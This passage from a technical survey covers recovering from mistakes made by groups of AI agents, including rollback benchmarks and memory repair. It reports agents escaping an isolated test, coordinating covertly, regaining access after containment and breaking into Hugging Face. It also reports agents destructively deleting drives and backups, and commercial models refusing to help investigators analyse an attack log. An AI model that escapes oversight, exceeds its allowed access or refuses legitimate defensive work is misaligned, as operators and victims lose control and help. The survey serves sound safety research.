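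CoAgent's notices can spare an agent from starting again. In the case of the trial copy with the faulty software version, the second agent received a notice that the version had changed. It read the new version, concluded that the change affected only one setting of its copy, and corrected that setting with one command, 6.4 seconds after the change. A conventional method that aborts and restarts the agent took about 29 seconds. On the ten conflicting jobs, the conventional method was slower than running the agents one after another and cost 1.83 times as much. This kind of repair limits the domino effect because an agent revises only the part of its work that depended on the change.

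The method depends on the agent's judgement. Lyu and colleagues found that in 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The method also assumes that every change goes through a registered tool.

Because writing an undo step for every tool by hand would be laborious, Lyu and colleagues let another agent build tools during the work. Over 71 tasks on a live cluster, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and the agent found a working undo step for each. Clusters may be an easy case, because a program can save and restore the old values of many of their settings.

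### Recovery after someone else has worked

Waghmare and Sufi directly tested what a rollback does to later work by people outside the system, which none of these tests measures. An agent edited a text file, and in some cases another writer then changed the same line or a different paragraph. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the text, and the results were the same for all four.

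| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | File left as it is | File left as it is |

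A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It reverses the agent's changes wherever nobody has since changed the same lines, and leaves the rest for a person to decide. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated a failure to save the original, and the system blocked the agent's edit.

The database tests included a more precise form of conditional restoration. After an agent had changed a value in SQLite, the experimenters ran a command that restored the old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. The command restored the old value when nobody had changed anything else and when someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the command had no effect, so the later value survived.

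Exact restoration can fail in small ways even when nobody else is involved. Creating a table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left an empty internal table in the database. In Git, a programmer can stage one version of a file, which marks it for the next commit, and then keep editing the file. After the agent unstaged such a file, staging it again selected the newer text instead of the version the programmer had chosen.

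The label for a single action can understate or overstate how hard the action is to undo. The Git merge commit was harder to restore than its label suggested. Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists the command that changes database values as irreversible, but the experimenters had saved the old values and so reversed it exactly.

The most serious failures looked like successful recoveries. In SQLite, deleting the agent's table also destroyed another user's row, but a test that compared the result only with the initial state would have counted the recovery as fully successful. A rollback test therefore has to check both whether the mistaken change is gone and whether later work is still there.

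The tests were small, and the other writer always finished before the recovery began. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens if someone saves an edit after the program checks the file but before it writes the old version back, which could occur in a busy system.

### A feasibility record

These findings suggest what an operator should know before choosing a way to undo a joint action. The following record is a construction for illustration, not a published measure. It describes one recovery plan for one joint action and has five entries:

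- Coverage: the share of the action's effects that lie inside the declared recovery boundary, with a list of those outside it.
- Fidelity: how many of the covered effects the plan would restore exactly, how many it would only compensate for, and how many it would leave.
- Later work preserved: the share of legitimate later changes that would survive.
- Time left: for each effect with a deadline, the deadline minus the time at which the plan would reach that effect. The smallest of these differences goes into the record.
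- Other agents rolled back: the agents, besides the one that made the mistake, whose work the plan would also reverse.

Fidelity and preservation of later work should be reported separately, not averaged. In the text-file tests with a later edit to another paragraph, restoring the whole file has a fidelity of 1 and preserves none of the later work, while leaving the file alone has a fidelity of 0 and preserves all of it. Both average 0.5, although restoring the file destroys somebody's work and leaving it alone only postpones the decision.

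Suppose that at 9:00 a pricing agent imports a price list with a misplaced decimal point and changes 40 prices in a shop's database. A web agent copies the prices onto 40 product pages, an ordering agent places two orders with suppliers, and a newsletter agent emails one of the prices to subscribers. If the newsletter counts as one effect, the four agents have produced 83 effects.

A clerk notices the problem at 11:00. By then, staff and a translation agent have improved the text of 12 product pages, and on three of them the changes are on the same line as the price. The suppliers accept cancellations for a fee until noon. The boundary includes the database, the pages and the orders, but not what subscribers have read.

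The clerk could load last night's copy of the prices and pages. Or she could undo the changes selectively by first cancelling the orders, then restoring each price that is still set to the agent's value, and merging the pages.

| Entry | Load last night's copy | Undo selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82 of 83 (not the newsletter) | 82 of 83 (not the newsletter) |
| Fidelity | 80 restored, 2 left | 77 restored, 2 compensated, 3 left for a person |
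| Later work preserved | 0 of 12 edits | 12 of 12 edits |
| Time left | None, since the plan never cancels the orders | 40 minutes, if cancelling takes 20 |
| Other agents rolled back | Web agent, translation agent | Web agent, ordering agent |

Using last night's copy would give slightly more exact restorations, but it would also erase 12 useful edits and leave the shop with two orders it doesn't want. If the copy included the ordering agent's records, the agent might place those orders again.

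Both plans reverse the work of two other agents, but for different reasons. The web agent and the ordering agent used the wrong prices. The translation agent did not use them and would lose its work only because it edited the same pages.

Coverage is 82 out of 83 when counted by item, but three out of four when counted by system. Neither figure shows that the missing effect is the one customers have seen, so the list of excluded effects is more informative than the share covered.

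The record also changes with time. If the clerk had noticed at 11:50, it would have been too late to cancel the orders, and at the same rate of editing there would have been about five more edits to protect. Before the agents act, an operator can fill in the coverage and the deadlines but can only estimate the later work. The fidelity entry is a forecast until someone has tried the plan on a copy of the system.

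## Testing recovery by experiment

An experimenter can test a recovery plan by letting agents work on a copy of the system, causing a fault, having someone attempt the recovery and then inspecting the result. The inspection has to cover both the final state and the history of effects on outside services, because a database can look correct even though a payment went out twice. Ding and colleagues found no comparison of recovery methods for agents' shared memory on a common benchmark, and the experiments below all measure different things.

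### UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when a service carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment service takes the money, the connection drops, and the agent receives only a timeout error. Trying again may charge the customer twice, but if the request had never arrived, giving up would mean the customer isn't charged at all.

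The experimenters run every task in pairs with the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the fault. For pair i, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes the task without the fault, and Fᵢ is 1 if it completes the task despite the fault. The conditional recovery success rate is

CRSR = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

so it counts only the pairs in which the agent could do the task in the first place. One program checks the final state of the databases, code repositories and other services, and another goes through the log of every call. The duplicate effect rate is the share of all trials in which some effect happened more than once, and the missing effect rate is the share in which a required effect never happened.

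The main study tested every combination of 12 tasks, two small Llama language models (8 billion and 3 billion parameters), two ways of connecting the models to tools and three recovery methods. It repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 2,880 pairs.

| Recovery method | Success without the fault | Conditional recovery | Trials with duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry, up to three times | 83.54% | 42.77% | 53.33% |
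| Retry with a reference number that lets the service recognise a repeat | 83.54% | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retry with a journal kept on the agent's side | 83.54% | 43.89% | 51.67% |
| All three | 83.54% | 46.72% | 50.14% |

The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of reference numbers over simple retry runs from 0 to 24 percentage points. The interval is wide because the trials cover only 12 tasks, and repeating a task 20 times gives little information about other tasks.

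With simple retry, the agents recovered every time on three tasks and never on five. Most of this difference comes from how the services handle repeated requests. Git rejects a release tag that already exists, so a second attempt does no harm, but retrying on a customer database without such protection renewed the same contract twice. The average of 46.72% therefore depends heavily on which tasks the experimenters chose.

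Recovery rates did not match the usual reversibility labels. With simple retry, the agents recovered in 48% of trials on irreversible tasks and 33% on compensable ones, because one of the two irreversible tasks used a service that ignores repeated requests. UndoBench mainly tests whether an agent can finish a task exactly once, and doesn't test whether anyone can undo the finished task. In StreamBench, by contrast, agents have to undo work after the user changes the request.

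Sah and colleagues later repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These completed 81% and 78% of the tasks when there was no fault, but their conditional recovery with simple retry was 21% and 22%. Duplicate effects occurred in 66% and 51% of the trials. The results show that the problem is not confined to weak models, but the intervals for recovery (3% to 44% and 0% to 50%) are too wide to show that larger models recover worse than small ones.

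In another test with the commercial models, the experimenters changed all 12 services to recognise repeated requests. Conditional recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and no duplicates occurred. An operator who controls the services may therefore gain more by changing them than by choosing a different agent.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With simple retry, the commercial models recovered in 78% of trials if the fault came before the service had changed anything and in 21% if it came afterwards. On four tasks that a fault could interrupt halfway, all three methods in the table failed every time. A fourth method, which checks the service before trying again, always recovered one of these tasks and never recovered the other three.

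This fourth method had a perfect record in one set of trials with lost confirmations, but only because the service always carried out the request before the connection dropped. On 7 of the 12 tasks, the method could not check the service, so it did not retry. If some requests had never arrived, not retrying would have left their effects missing. A test of recovery therefore needs to include both requests that were carried out and requests that never arrived.

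Each UndoBench trial involves one fault and no interacting agents, and nobody else changes the data during recovery, so the benchmark cannot measure interaction effects or the loss of later work. Sah and colleagues also left out checkpoints and sagas, partly because an operator cannot snapshot an outside payment service. Their results do not apply to rollback systems such as Cordon.

### Recovery time in MTTR-A

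Companies that run databases often set a recovery-time objective, which is the longest interruption they will accept, and a recovery-point objective, which is how much recent work they are prepared to lose. Ding and colleagues found that research on agent memory had not adopted these terms. Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts a related measure, the mean time to recovery, to multi-agent systems. For one fault, the recovery time is

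ΔT = T_detect + T_decide + T_execute

where the three parts are the time to notice the fault, to choose a response and to carry it out. MTTR-A is the average of ΔT over an agent's faults, averaged again over all agents. The paper also defines MTBF, the average time between the end of one fault and the start of the next, and a normalised recovery ratio:

NRR = 1 − MTTR-A / MTBF

The experiment ran a three-step workflow 200 times. The first step looked up a news article for a query and calculated how similar the two were. The second reported "drift" (a loss of coherence in the system's reasoning) if the similarity was below 0.6, and occasionally at random. The third carried out one of four responses with a simulated delay.

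| Response | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tool call | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Roll back | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person for approval | 21 | 12.22 s |

The median over all runs was 6.21 seconds and the MTBF was 6.73 seconds, so NRR is 0.077. The 12 seconds for human approval reflect a simulation setting, so they aren't evidence of how fast people approve things.

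Recovery took up about 48% of the running time, not the roughly 8% that Barak Or infers from the ratio. The paper's formula for the share of time without a fault, MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR-A), gives 6.73 / 12.94, or 52%.

The average recovery time of a group's agents can also be misleading. If nine agents recover in 10 seconds and a tenth takes an hour, the average is about 6 minutes, but anyone who needs all ten has to wait an hour. The time until the last necessary agent recovers would be a better measure of group recovery.

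A second difficulty is deciding when recovery time starts. In the paper's formal definition it starts when the system detects the fault, even though the sum above includes the time to detect it. The recovery time of an undetected fault is then undefined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed multi-agent runs, and an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 29 of them. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, according to a language model's estimates, and the visible failure came much later. The model's estimate was within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs where people had labelled the decisive mistake. An experimenter who causes the fault knows exactly when it began and can measure recovery time from that point.

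Even an accurate MTTR-A would describe only the agents' reasoning. In the refund case, suppose the three agents notice within six seconds that the parcel had arrived and correct their plans. By this measure they have recovered, but the customer still has the $120 and has read the email.

*BackBench*, a set of 50 scenarios in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), tests whether an agent can bring a computer back to a safe state. Each scenario starts after harm has occurred, for example with personal data exposed or a malicious program running. This is closer to a test of repair than of undoing, since the safe state need not be the computer's original one.

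### Repairing an agent's memory

Agents often keep notes from one session to the next, and an error in one note can lead to others. If a note wrongly lists red shoes as a customer's preference, the agent may search for red shoes, recommend a pair and write more notes about the search. Deleting the first note doesn't undo these later actions or remove the later notes, and wiping the whole memory also deletes the correct notes.

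*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing an agent's memory more selectively. The method assumes that someone has already identified the faulty notes and that the agent's software has logged what each step read and wrote. It uses this log to find everything that depends on the faulty notes, but keeps any dependent result that at least one unaffected source also supports. It then deletes the faulty notes and repeats only the affected steps that the final answer depends on.

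Researchers used 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support to test a method for repairing faulty notes in an agent's memory. The notes contained false values, outdated information, another user's details or a distorted summary. A repair succeeded if the agent's new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request to see whether the mistake came back.

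| Method | Correct after repair | Of these, wrong when repeated | Correct both times | Unaffected notes kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but repeating every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |
| A language model chooses what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Wiping the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |

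The column "Correct both times" is not in the paper. It is the share of repairs that succeeded multiplied by the share of those that held up, and it is approximate because the experimenters left out repeats they could not judge. By this measure, dependency-guided repair does worse than letting a language model choose what to repair. Repeating every possible step gives the most lasting repair but takes about four times as many model calls. The mistake came back most often when the faulty note was outdated information, where it returned after 78% of successful repairs.

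On another 50 cases, most with several faulty notes, dependency-guided repair succeeded in 68.0% and the next best method in 54.0%. Every figure comes from a single run. The main test also rarely exercised the part of the method that removes notes derived from faulty ones. Of 143 such notes, 141 passed the check for independent support, and the system removed none. The results therefore mostly measure how well the system deletes notes known to be faulty and works out a new answer.

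Wang and colleagues state that their rollback cannot undo irreversible effects outside the agent. If the agent has already ordered the red shoes, correcting its memory and its answer does not cancel the order. The system can safely repeat a tool call with outside effects only if the experimenter can reset the service or compensate for the first call.

### A test for groups

None of these experiments measures whether people can undo what a group of agents has done to a shared system. The following test would measure this, but it is an illustrative example, not a published method.

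1. Declare the party, the means, the time limit and the recovery boundary.
2. Save the state of the whole system, including the agents' contexts and the simulated outside services.
3. Starting from this state each time, run every agent alone, then subsets of the agents, then the whole group.
4. After each run, have a script add some legitimate later work, such as a colleague's edits.
5. Let the named party attempt the repair without knowing which agents acted.
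6. Inspect the final state and the log of outside effects, and record whether the repair succeeded, how much later work it lost, how long it took and what it cost.

The experimenter should repeat each combination several times and also leave some runs unrepaired, since agents sometimes correct each other's mistakes without help.

The comparison is valid only if every run starts from the same state. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a suitable check. A script takes the same actions in five restored copies and in one original that has kept running, and all six must end in the same state with the same grade.

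Letting the agents act freely in each run shows what the group would do, but an agent may behave differently between runs. Replaying recorded tool calls keeps each agent's actions the same in every combination, so any difference in recovery comes from the combination. But the replayed calls must change the copy. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which studies 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems, points out that replaying a stored "success" message does not create the object the original call created.

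The final inspection must also wait until all effects are permanent and visible to others, because, as Mraz and colleagues note, a service may accept a request before then.

Suppose a company has four agents that work with its customer database. A format agent removes the country codes from all phone numbers. A storage agent deletes last night's snapshot, and a cleanup agent deletes an old spreadsheet with the same numbers. A messaging agent texts every customer. The staff have two hours to restore the phone numbers, and in the meantime colleagues have corrected 12 addresses. With staff time at $48 an hour, 20 trials of each combination might give these invented results:

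| Agents that act | Numbers restored | Corrected addresses lost | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 20 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 10 min | $8 |
| Format and cleanup | 20 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 10 min | $8 |
| Format and storage | 20 of 20 | 12 of 12 | 45 min | $36 |
| All four | 0 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 2 h (limit) | $96 |

The staff can use the snapshot to restore only the phone numbers. If it is gone, they have to import the spreadsheet, which replaces each customer's whole entry and so erases the corrected addresses. The share of successful recoveries stays at 100% until both the snapshot and the spreadsheet are gone, but recovery time and lost work show that recovery has become harder after one deletion.

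The test also gives an estimate of the interaction effect. Let r(J) be the share of trials in which the staff restore the phone numbers after the agents in the set J have acted. Putting 1 − r in place of the loss d in the earlier formula, and extending it to any number of agents, gives

I(J) = Πᵢ r({i}) − r(J)

where the product runs over the agents in J. Here each agent alone has a share of 1 and the whole group has a share of 0, so I is 1, the largest possible value.

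### How the choice of trials and boundary inflates a score

Four agents form 15 combinations. In the example, the staff fail to restore the phone numbers only in the two that include the format, storage and cleanup agents together. If the boundary also includes the text messages, which nobody can take back, every combination with the messaging agent fails too. An experimenter could report the same repairs in any of these ways:

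| Combinations counted | Boundary: phone numbers | Boundary: phone numbers and text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All combinations | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Only those that changed something inside the boundary | 6 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| The whole group | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

If the company always runs all four agents, only the last row applies. The first two rows also count combinations in which there was nothing to restore. For example, the storage agent alone never touches a phone number, so the test counts the staff as successful even though they did nothing. UndoBench avoids a related problem by counting only pairs in which the agent could do the task. A group test should likewise count only runs in which the agents changed something inside the boundary.

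In larger groups, nobody can test every subset, and a random sample of small ones can easily miss a loss. Suppose a loss occurs whenever three particular agents out of 20 act together. A random subset of five agents has only a 0.9% chance of including all three, so 100 such subsets would miss the loss 41% of the time. A random subset of 15 agents has a 40% chance of including all three, so ten such subsets would miss the loss less than 1% of the time. Testing large subsets first is more efficient, unless some agents make backups that hide the loss when they take part.

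The choice of systems to study can unintentionally narrow what a recovery experiment covers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. None of the 95 runs harmed outside systems, because the tasks were questions and programming exercises in isolated environments. A local restore might well fix a smaller share of failures among agents that send payments and emails.

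Readers can detect these problems if the experimenter reports the whole group's result separately from the subsets' results, and states how many subsets of each size were tested and how they were chosen. The report should give a score for each boundary and list the effects that the boundary excludes. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built from several agents, also recommends recording the recovery boundary, the corrective actions and the resulting state. The experimenter should publish the boundaries before the first run, because anyone who sets them afterwards may be tempted to exclude effects that nobody managed to restore.

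Results for each scenario are more informative than one average, as the UndoBench tasks show. The number of trials matters too. If the staff succeed in all 20 trials of one combination, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to that combination and starting state.

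## What people need in order to repair a group's actions

In the invented test with the customer database, the staff restored the phone numbers in ten minutes as long as the snapshot existed. They could start at once because the experimenter had told them what to restore and how. At a real company, somebody first has to notice that the numbers are wrong, find out what changed them, get permission to overwrite the table and find a colleague who knows how to do it. The snapshot may expire in the meantime, so even an undo that works every time in a test may not lead to a repair.

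### Eight conditions

The conditions in this table and the quantities for measuring them are illustrative, not a published scale. An operator can measure most of the conditions in a drill and the rest after an incident.

| Condition | What people need | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | To notice that something is wrong | Time from the first unwanted effect to the first alert that someone acts on |
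| Tracing | To know what the agents changed | Share of the changes that staff can find and link to an agent's action |
| Authority | Permission to change every affected system | Share of affected systems whose owners have approved the repair |
| Access | Working passwords, backups and tools | Share of affected systems that staff can enter without the agents' help |
| Skill | Someone on duty who can do the work | Share of drills that the staff on duty complete |
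| Time | To finish before the means of repair expire | Time left, minus the time the remaining steps will take |
| Cost | Money and labour | Cost of the repair divided by the loss it would remove |
| Consent | Acceptance by the people affected | Share of them who know what happened and accept the result |

Repairs require both authority and access, which are easy to confuse. The owner of a database may approve a repair that nobody has the password to carry out, and an engineer with the password may have no right to overwrite a colleague's data. An experimenter can measure how well staff trace changes by planting a known number and counting how many they find. A drill that tests repair skill should use whoever is on duty, because the engineer who wrote the recovery procedure will nearly always succeed with it.

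Suppose the format agent removes the country codes at 2 p.m. on a Friday, and the backup service keeps the earlier snapshot for another 72 hours. The first complaint arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday. The staff take two hours to trace the fault, an hour to get the owner's approval and half an hour to find someone with the backup password. The restore takes ten minutes and ends at 12:40, 80 minutes before the snapshot expires. Almost 71 hours have passed since the mistake, 67 of them before the first complaint. If the owner had been away until the afternoon, the snapshot could have expired before the restore. Under MTTR-A, the tracing, the approval and the search for the password would all fall into the single "decide" stage, although each delay has a different remedy.

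The conditions also multiply. If cₖ means that condition k holds, the chance of a repair is

P(repair) = Πₖ P(cₖ | c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

If each of the eight conditions has a 95% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the chance of a repair is only about 66%. The formula uses conditional probabilities because the conditions often fail together. For example, an outage that silences the alarms may also lock staff out of the backups.

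### Failed repairs in 695 incidents

Public reports give some idea of which conditions fail in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how things go wrong between agents and the people who use or encounter them. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and selected those that involved any of 98 agent products, had an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates.

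They then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255. In 135 of these the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the problem did not arise between the agent and people. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In a random sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the searches missed more than 200 in all.

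The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also recorded how much the agent did on its own. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens once something has gone wrong:

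| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The last row covers cases in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. At low autonomy, they usually needed the system to correct something it had written. For example, Microsoft's Copilot described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it reappeared after three days.

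When agents had high autonomy, people needed to reverse what an agent had done, and the agent had sometimes destroyed the means of doing so. A Google coding agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with all its volume-level backups, in about nine seconds.

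The 42 cases make up 6% of all the incidents, with a share of 5% at low autonomy and 8% at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the collections contain what journalists and others chose to report. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so they involve different products. The study describes how repairs fail, but the 6% does not measure how often they fail, either in general or after joint actions. Neither collection has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, so the researchers could count a failed repair only if the news reports described one. The study also leaves out failures that take place entirely among agents, unless the consequences reach people.

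### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had helped one another through an unapproved message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators.

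OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an earlier alert, on 27 June, that responders traced to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on a server that supplied software packages. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. The recovery took two days, measured from the discovery to the restart of testing, and lasted only about one day.

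The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its monitoring had not marked the alerts as urgent enough during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

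To trace what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to help because the log contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A later passage from the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. That count includes only the actions the company could recover, so nobody can calculate what share of the total it found.

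The main repair work at the two companies was as follows:

| Task | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The sequence of events and every credential the agents had touched | The accounts, programs and storage areas the agents had created or used |
| Remove or disable | The agents' foothold in the affected clusters | 22 administrator accounts, 6 groups of running programs and 311 software repositories used for messages |
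| Replace | The affected credentials, then others as a precaution | Encryption keys for stored copies of the models (begun) |
| Rebuild | The compromised machines | A server cluster, a managed computing environment, a database and storage (begun) |

SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Pieces of code from OpenAI's tests were scattered across the machines, and staff could not distinguish them from programs designed to hide an intruder. Much of the repair work may therefore have been due to incomplete tracing rather than actual damage.

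OpenAI's repair continued after its first emergency measures. An alert on 19 July led it to the activity, and the next day it linked its agents' activity to Hugging Face's announcement. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed the accounts and programs listed above. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use and shut that down too. The first containment took 12 days if counted from 8 July, when agents reached the internet, or 24 days if counted from 26 June, when agents first took over the package server.

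Some effects could not be undone. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and read some of its internal data. Issuing new credentials compensates for the theft of the old ones by making them useless, but nothing similar can be done for code or data that someone has already copied. OpenAI also began removing files that the agents had left in a publicly accessible account at another service, but deleting them cannot rule out that someone had already read them.

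Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's account of its response gives the cost, the hours of work or the date the rebuilding ended. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had taken customers' data. SANS later reported that the company said the agents had taken no user data.

The independent investigation does not fill these gaps. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents had done. Greenblatt and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period OpenAI asked the investigators to examine as 7 to 13 July, while the online version of the report gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, so the evidence about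 the repair comes mainly from the companies that carried it out.

### Keeping a capability withdrawn

OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July did not last because the agents found a new route after staff had closed the old ones. Han and Boyle's proposal for reversible multi-agent systems addresses this problem. It is about withdrawing a group's ability to do something, not undoing what the group has already done.

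At an imagined delivery company, planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every trip needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes for it. The checking agents then learn to save verified routes for later use, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries become faster, and every agent still follows its rules. But the next time the supervisor tries to close a region, a checking agent sends a saved route over a repaired link to a dispatching agent, and vehicles keep driving in. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but doing so no longer closes the region.

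Han and Boyle define the interventions that would work as

F_h = {J : Risk_h(J) ≤ ε and Service_h(J) ≥ u}

where h is the history of the system up to now, including what the agents remember. J stands for any intervention the supervisor is authorised to make within the available time and resources. Risk is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect over a fixed period, allowing for the ways in which the agents are expected to adapt. Service is the useful work that continues. The supervisor sets the risk ceiling ε and the service floor u, or someone else with the authority to do so.

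Suppose the ceiling is 1% and the floor is 80% of normal deliveries to other regions. Withholding routes had a risk of 0.5% before the agents learned to store them. These invented figures show the position afterwards:

| Intervention | Risk that a vehicle enters the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold fresh routes | 40% | 95% | No |
| Withhold fresh routes and delete stored ones | 3% | 70% | No |
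| Require current permission for the region at dispatch | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Stop all deliveries | 0% | 0% | No |

The revocability frontier is the lowest risk the supervisor can achieve at each level of service. Deleting stored routes is not on the frontier, because a permission check at dispatch has a lower risk and keeps more deliveries running. Without that check, the set F_h would be empty, and the supervisor would have to accept either too much risk or too little service. Han and Boyle therefore want the company to build and test the check before withholding routes stops working, transfer any closures already in force, and only then retire the old method.

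An intervention can also work without anyone being able to show that it does. Han and Boyle call an intervention effective if it belongs to F_h for the actual history, and justified if it belongs to the corresponding set for every history consistent with the records. Suppose one dispatcher has transferred its right to send vehicles, and the log omits the transfer. The new holder may well go through the dispatch check, in which case the check is effective. But the check is not justified, because the supervisor cannot rule out that the new holder bypasses it.

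The same distinction applies to repairs. Some of the machines that Hugging Face rebuilt may have been clean already, but the staff had no way to tell. Better records would have let them leave any clean machines alone.

If a supervisor cuts a link to stop vehicles, a repair agent may treat the cut as an ordinary fault and restore the link. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should only propose changes, and that a process they cannot modify should approve them. They also suggest separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. Staff could apply limited, pre-approved restrictions at once and have them reviewed later, while restarting would need new evidence and independent approval. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding the compromised server, before the people leading its response knew that the message board existed. Such a rule might have delayed that restart, though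 nobody can say whether an independent reviewer would have found the problem.

This research agenda reports no experiments. Han and Boyle outline a test in which researchers copy a group of agents, let the copies remember and delegate differently, and give each copy the same order to stop, but they have not run it. The results would show whether people can prevent further damage, which matters because people may never finish a repair if the agents keep interfering. Stopping the agents would not undo what they had already done, such as delivering parcels to a region before it was closed.

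### Agents from different organisations

Authority is harder to obtain when the affected systems have different owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by the governance that all the agents share. The last column of the table is an inference about how their distinction applies to repair.

| Arrangement | Common governance | Who could order a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, for everything inside its own systems |
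| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own systems, and for others only as far as the rules provide |
| Open | No central authority | Nobody for the whole; each owner decides separately |

Companies can misjudge which arrangement they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that if a company builds a system to deal with human customers or suppliers, as soon as one of them uses an agent too, the system includes an agent the company does not govern. In the refund case, suppose the customer's own agent had read the shop's email and ordered a replacement from another seller. The shop's staff could not cancel that order and might never learn of it.

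Tracing is also harder across organisations, since each holds only part of the evidence. Reid and colleagues describe this problem within a single organisation, where the information needed to explain a failure may be scattered across several agents. One of their remedies is to log both what an agent received and what it inferred from it. Across organisations, such logs help only if each organisation is willing to share its own and the logs refer to the same events in the same way.

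The Hugging Face case shows how long this can take. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare their records to establish that they were probably dealing with the same incident.

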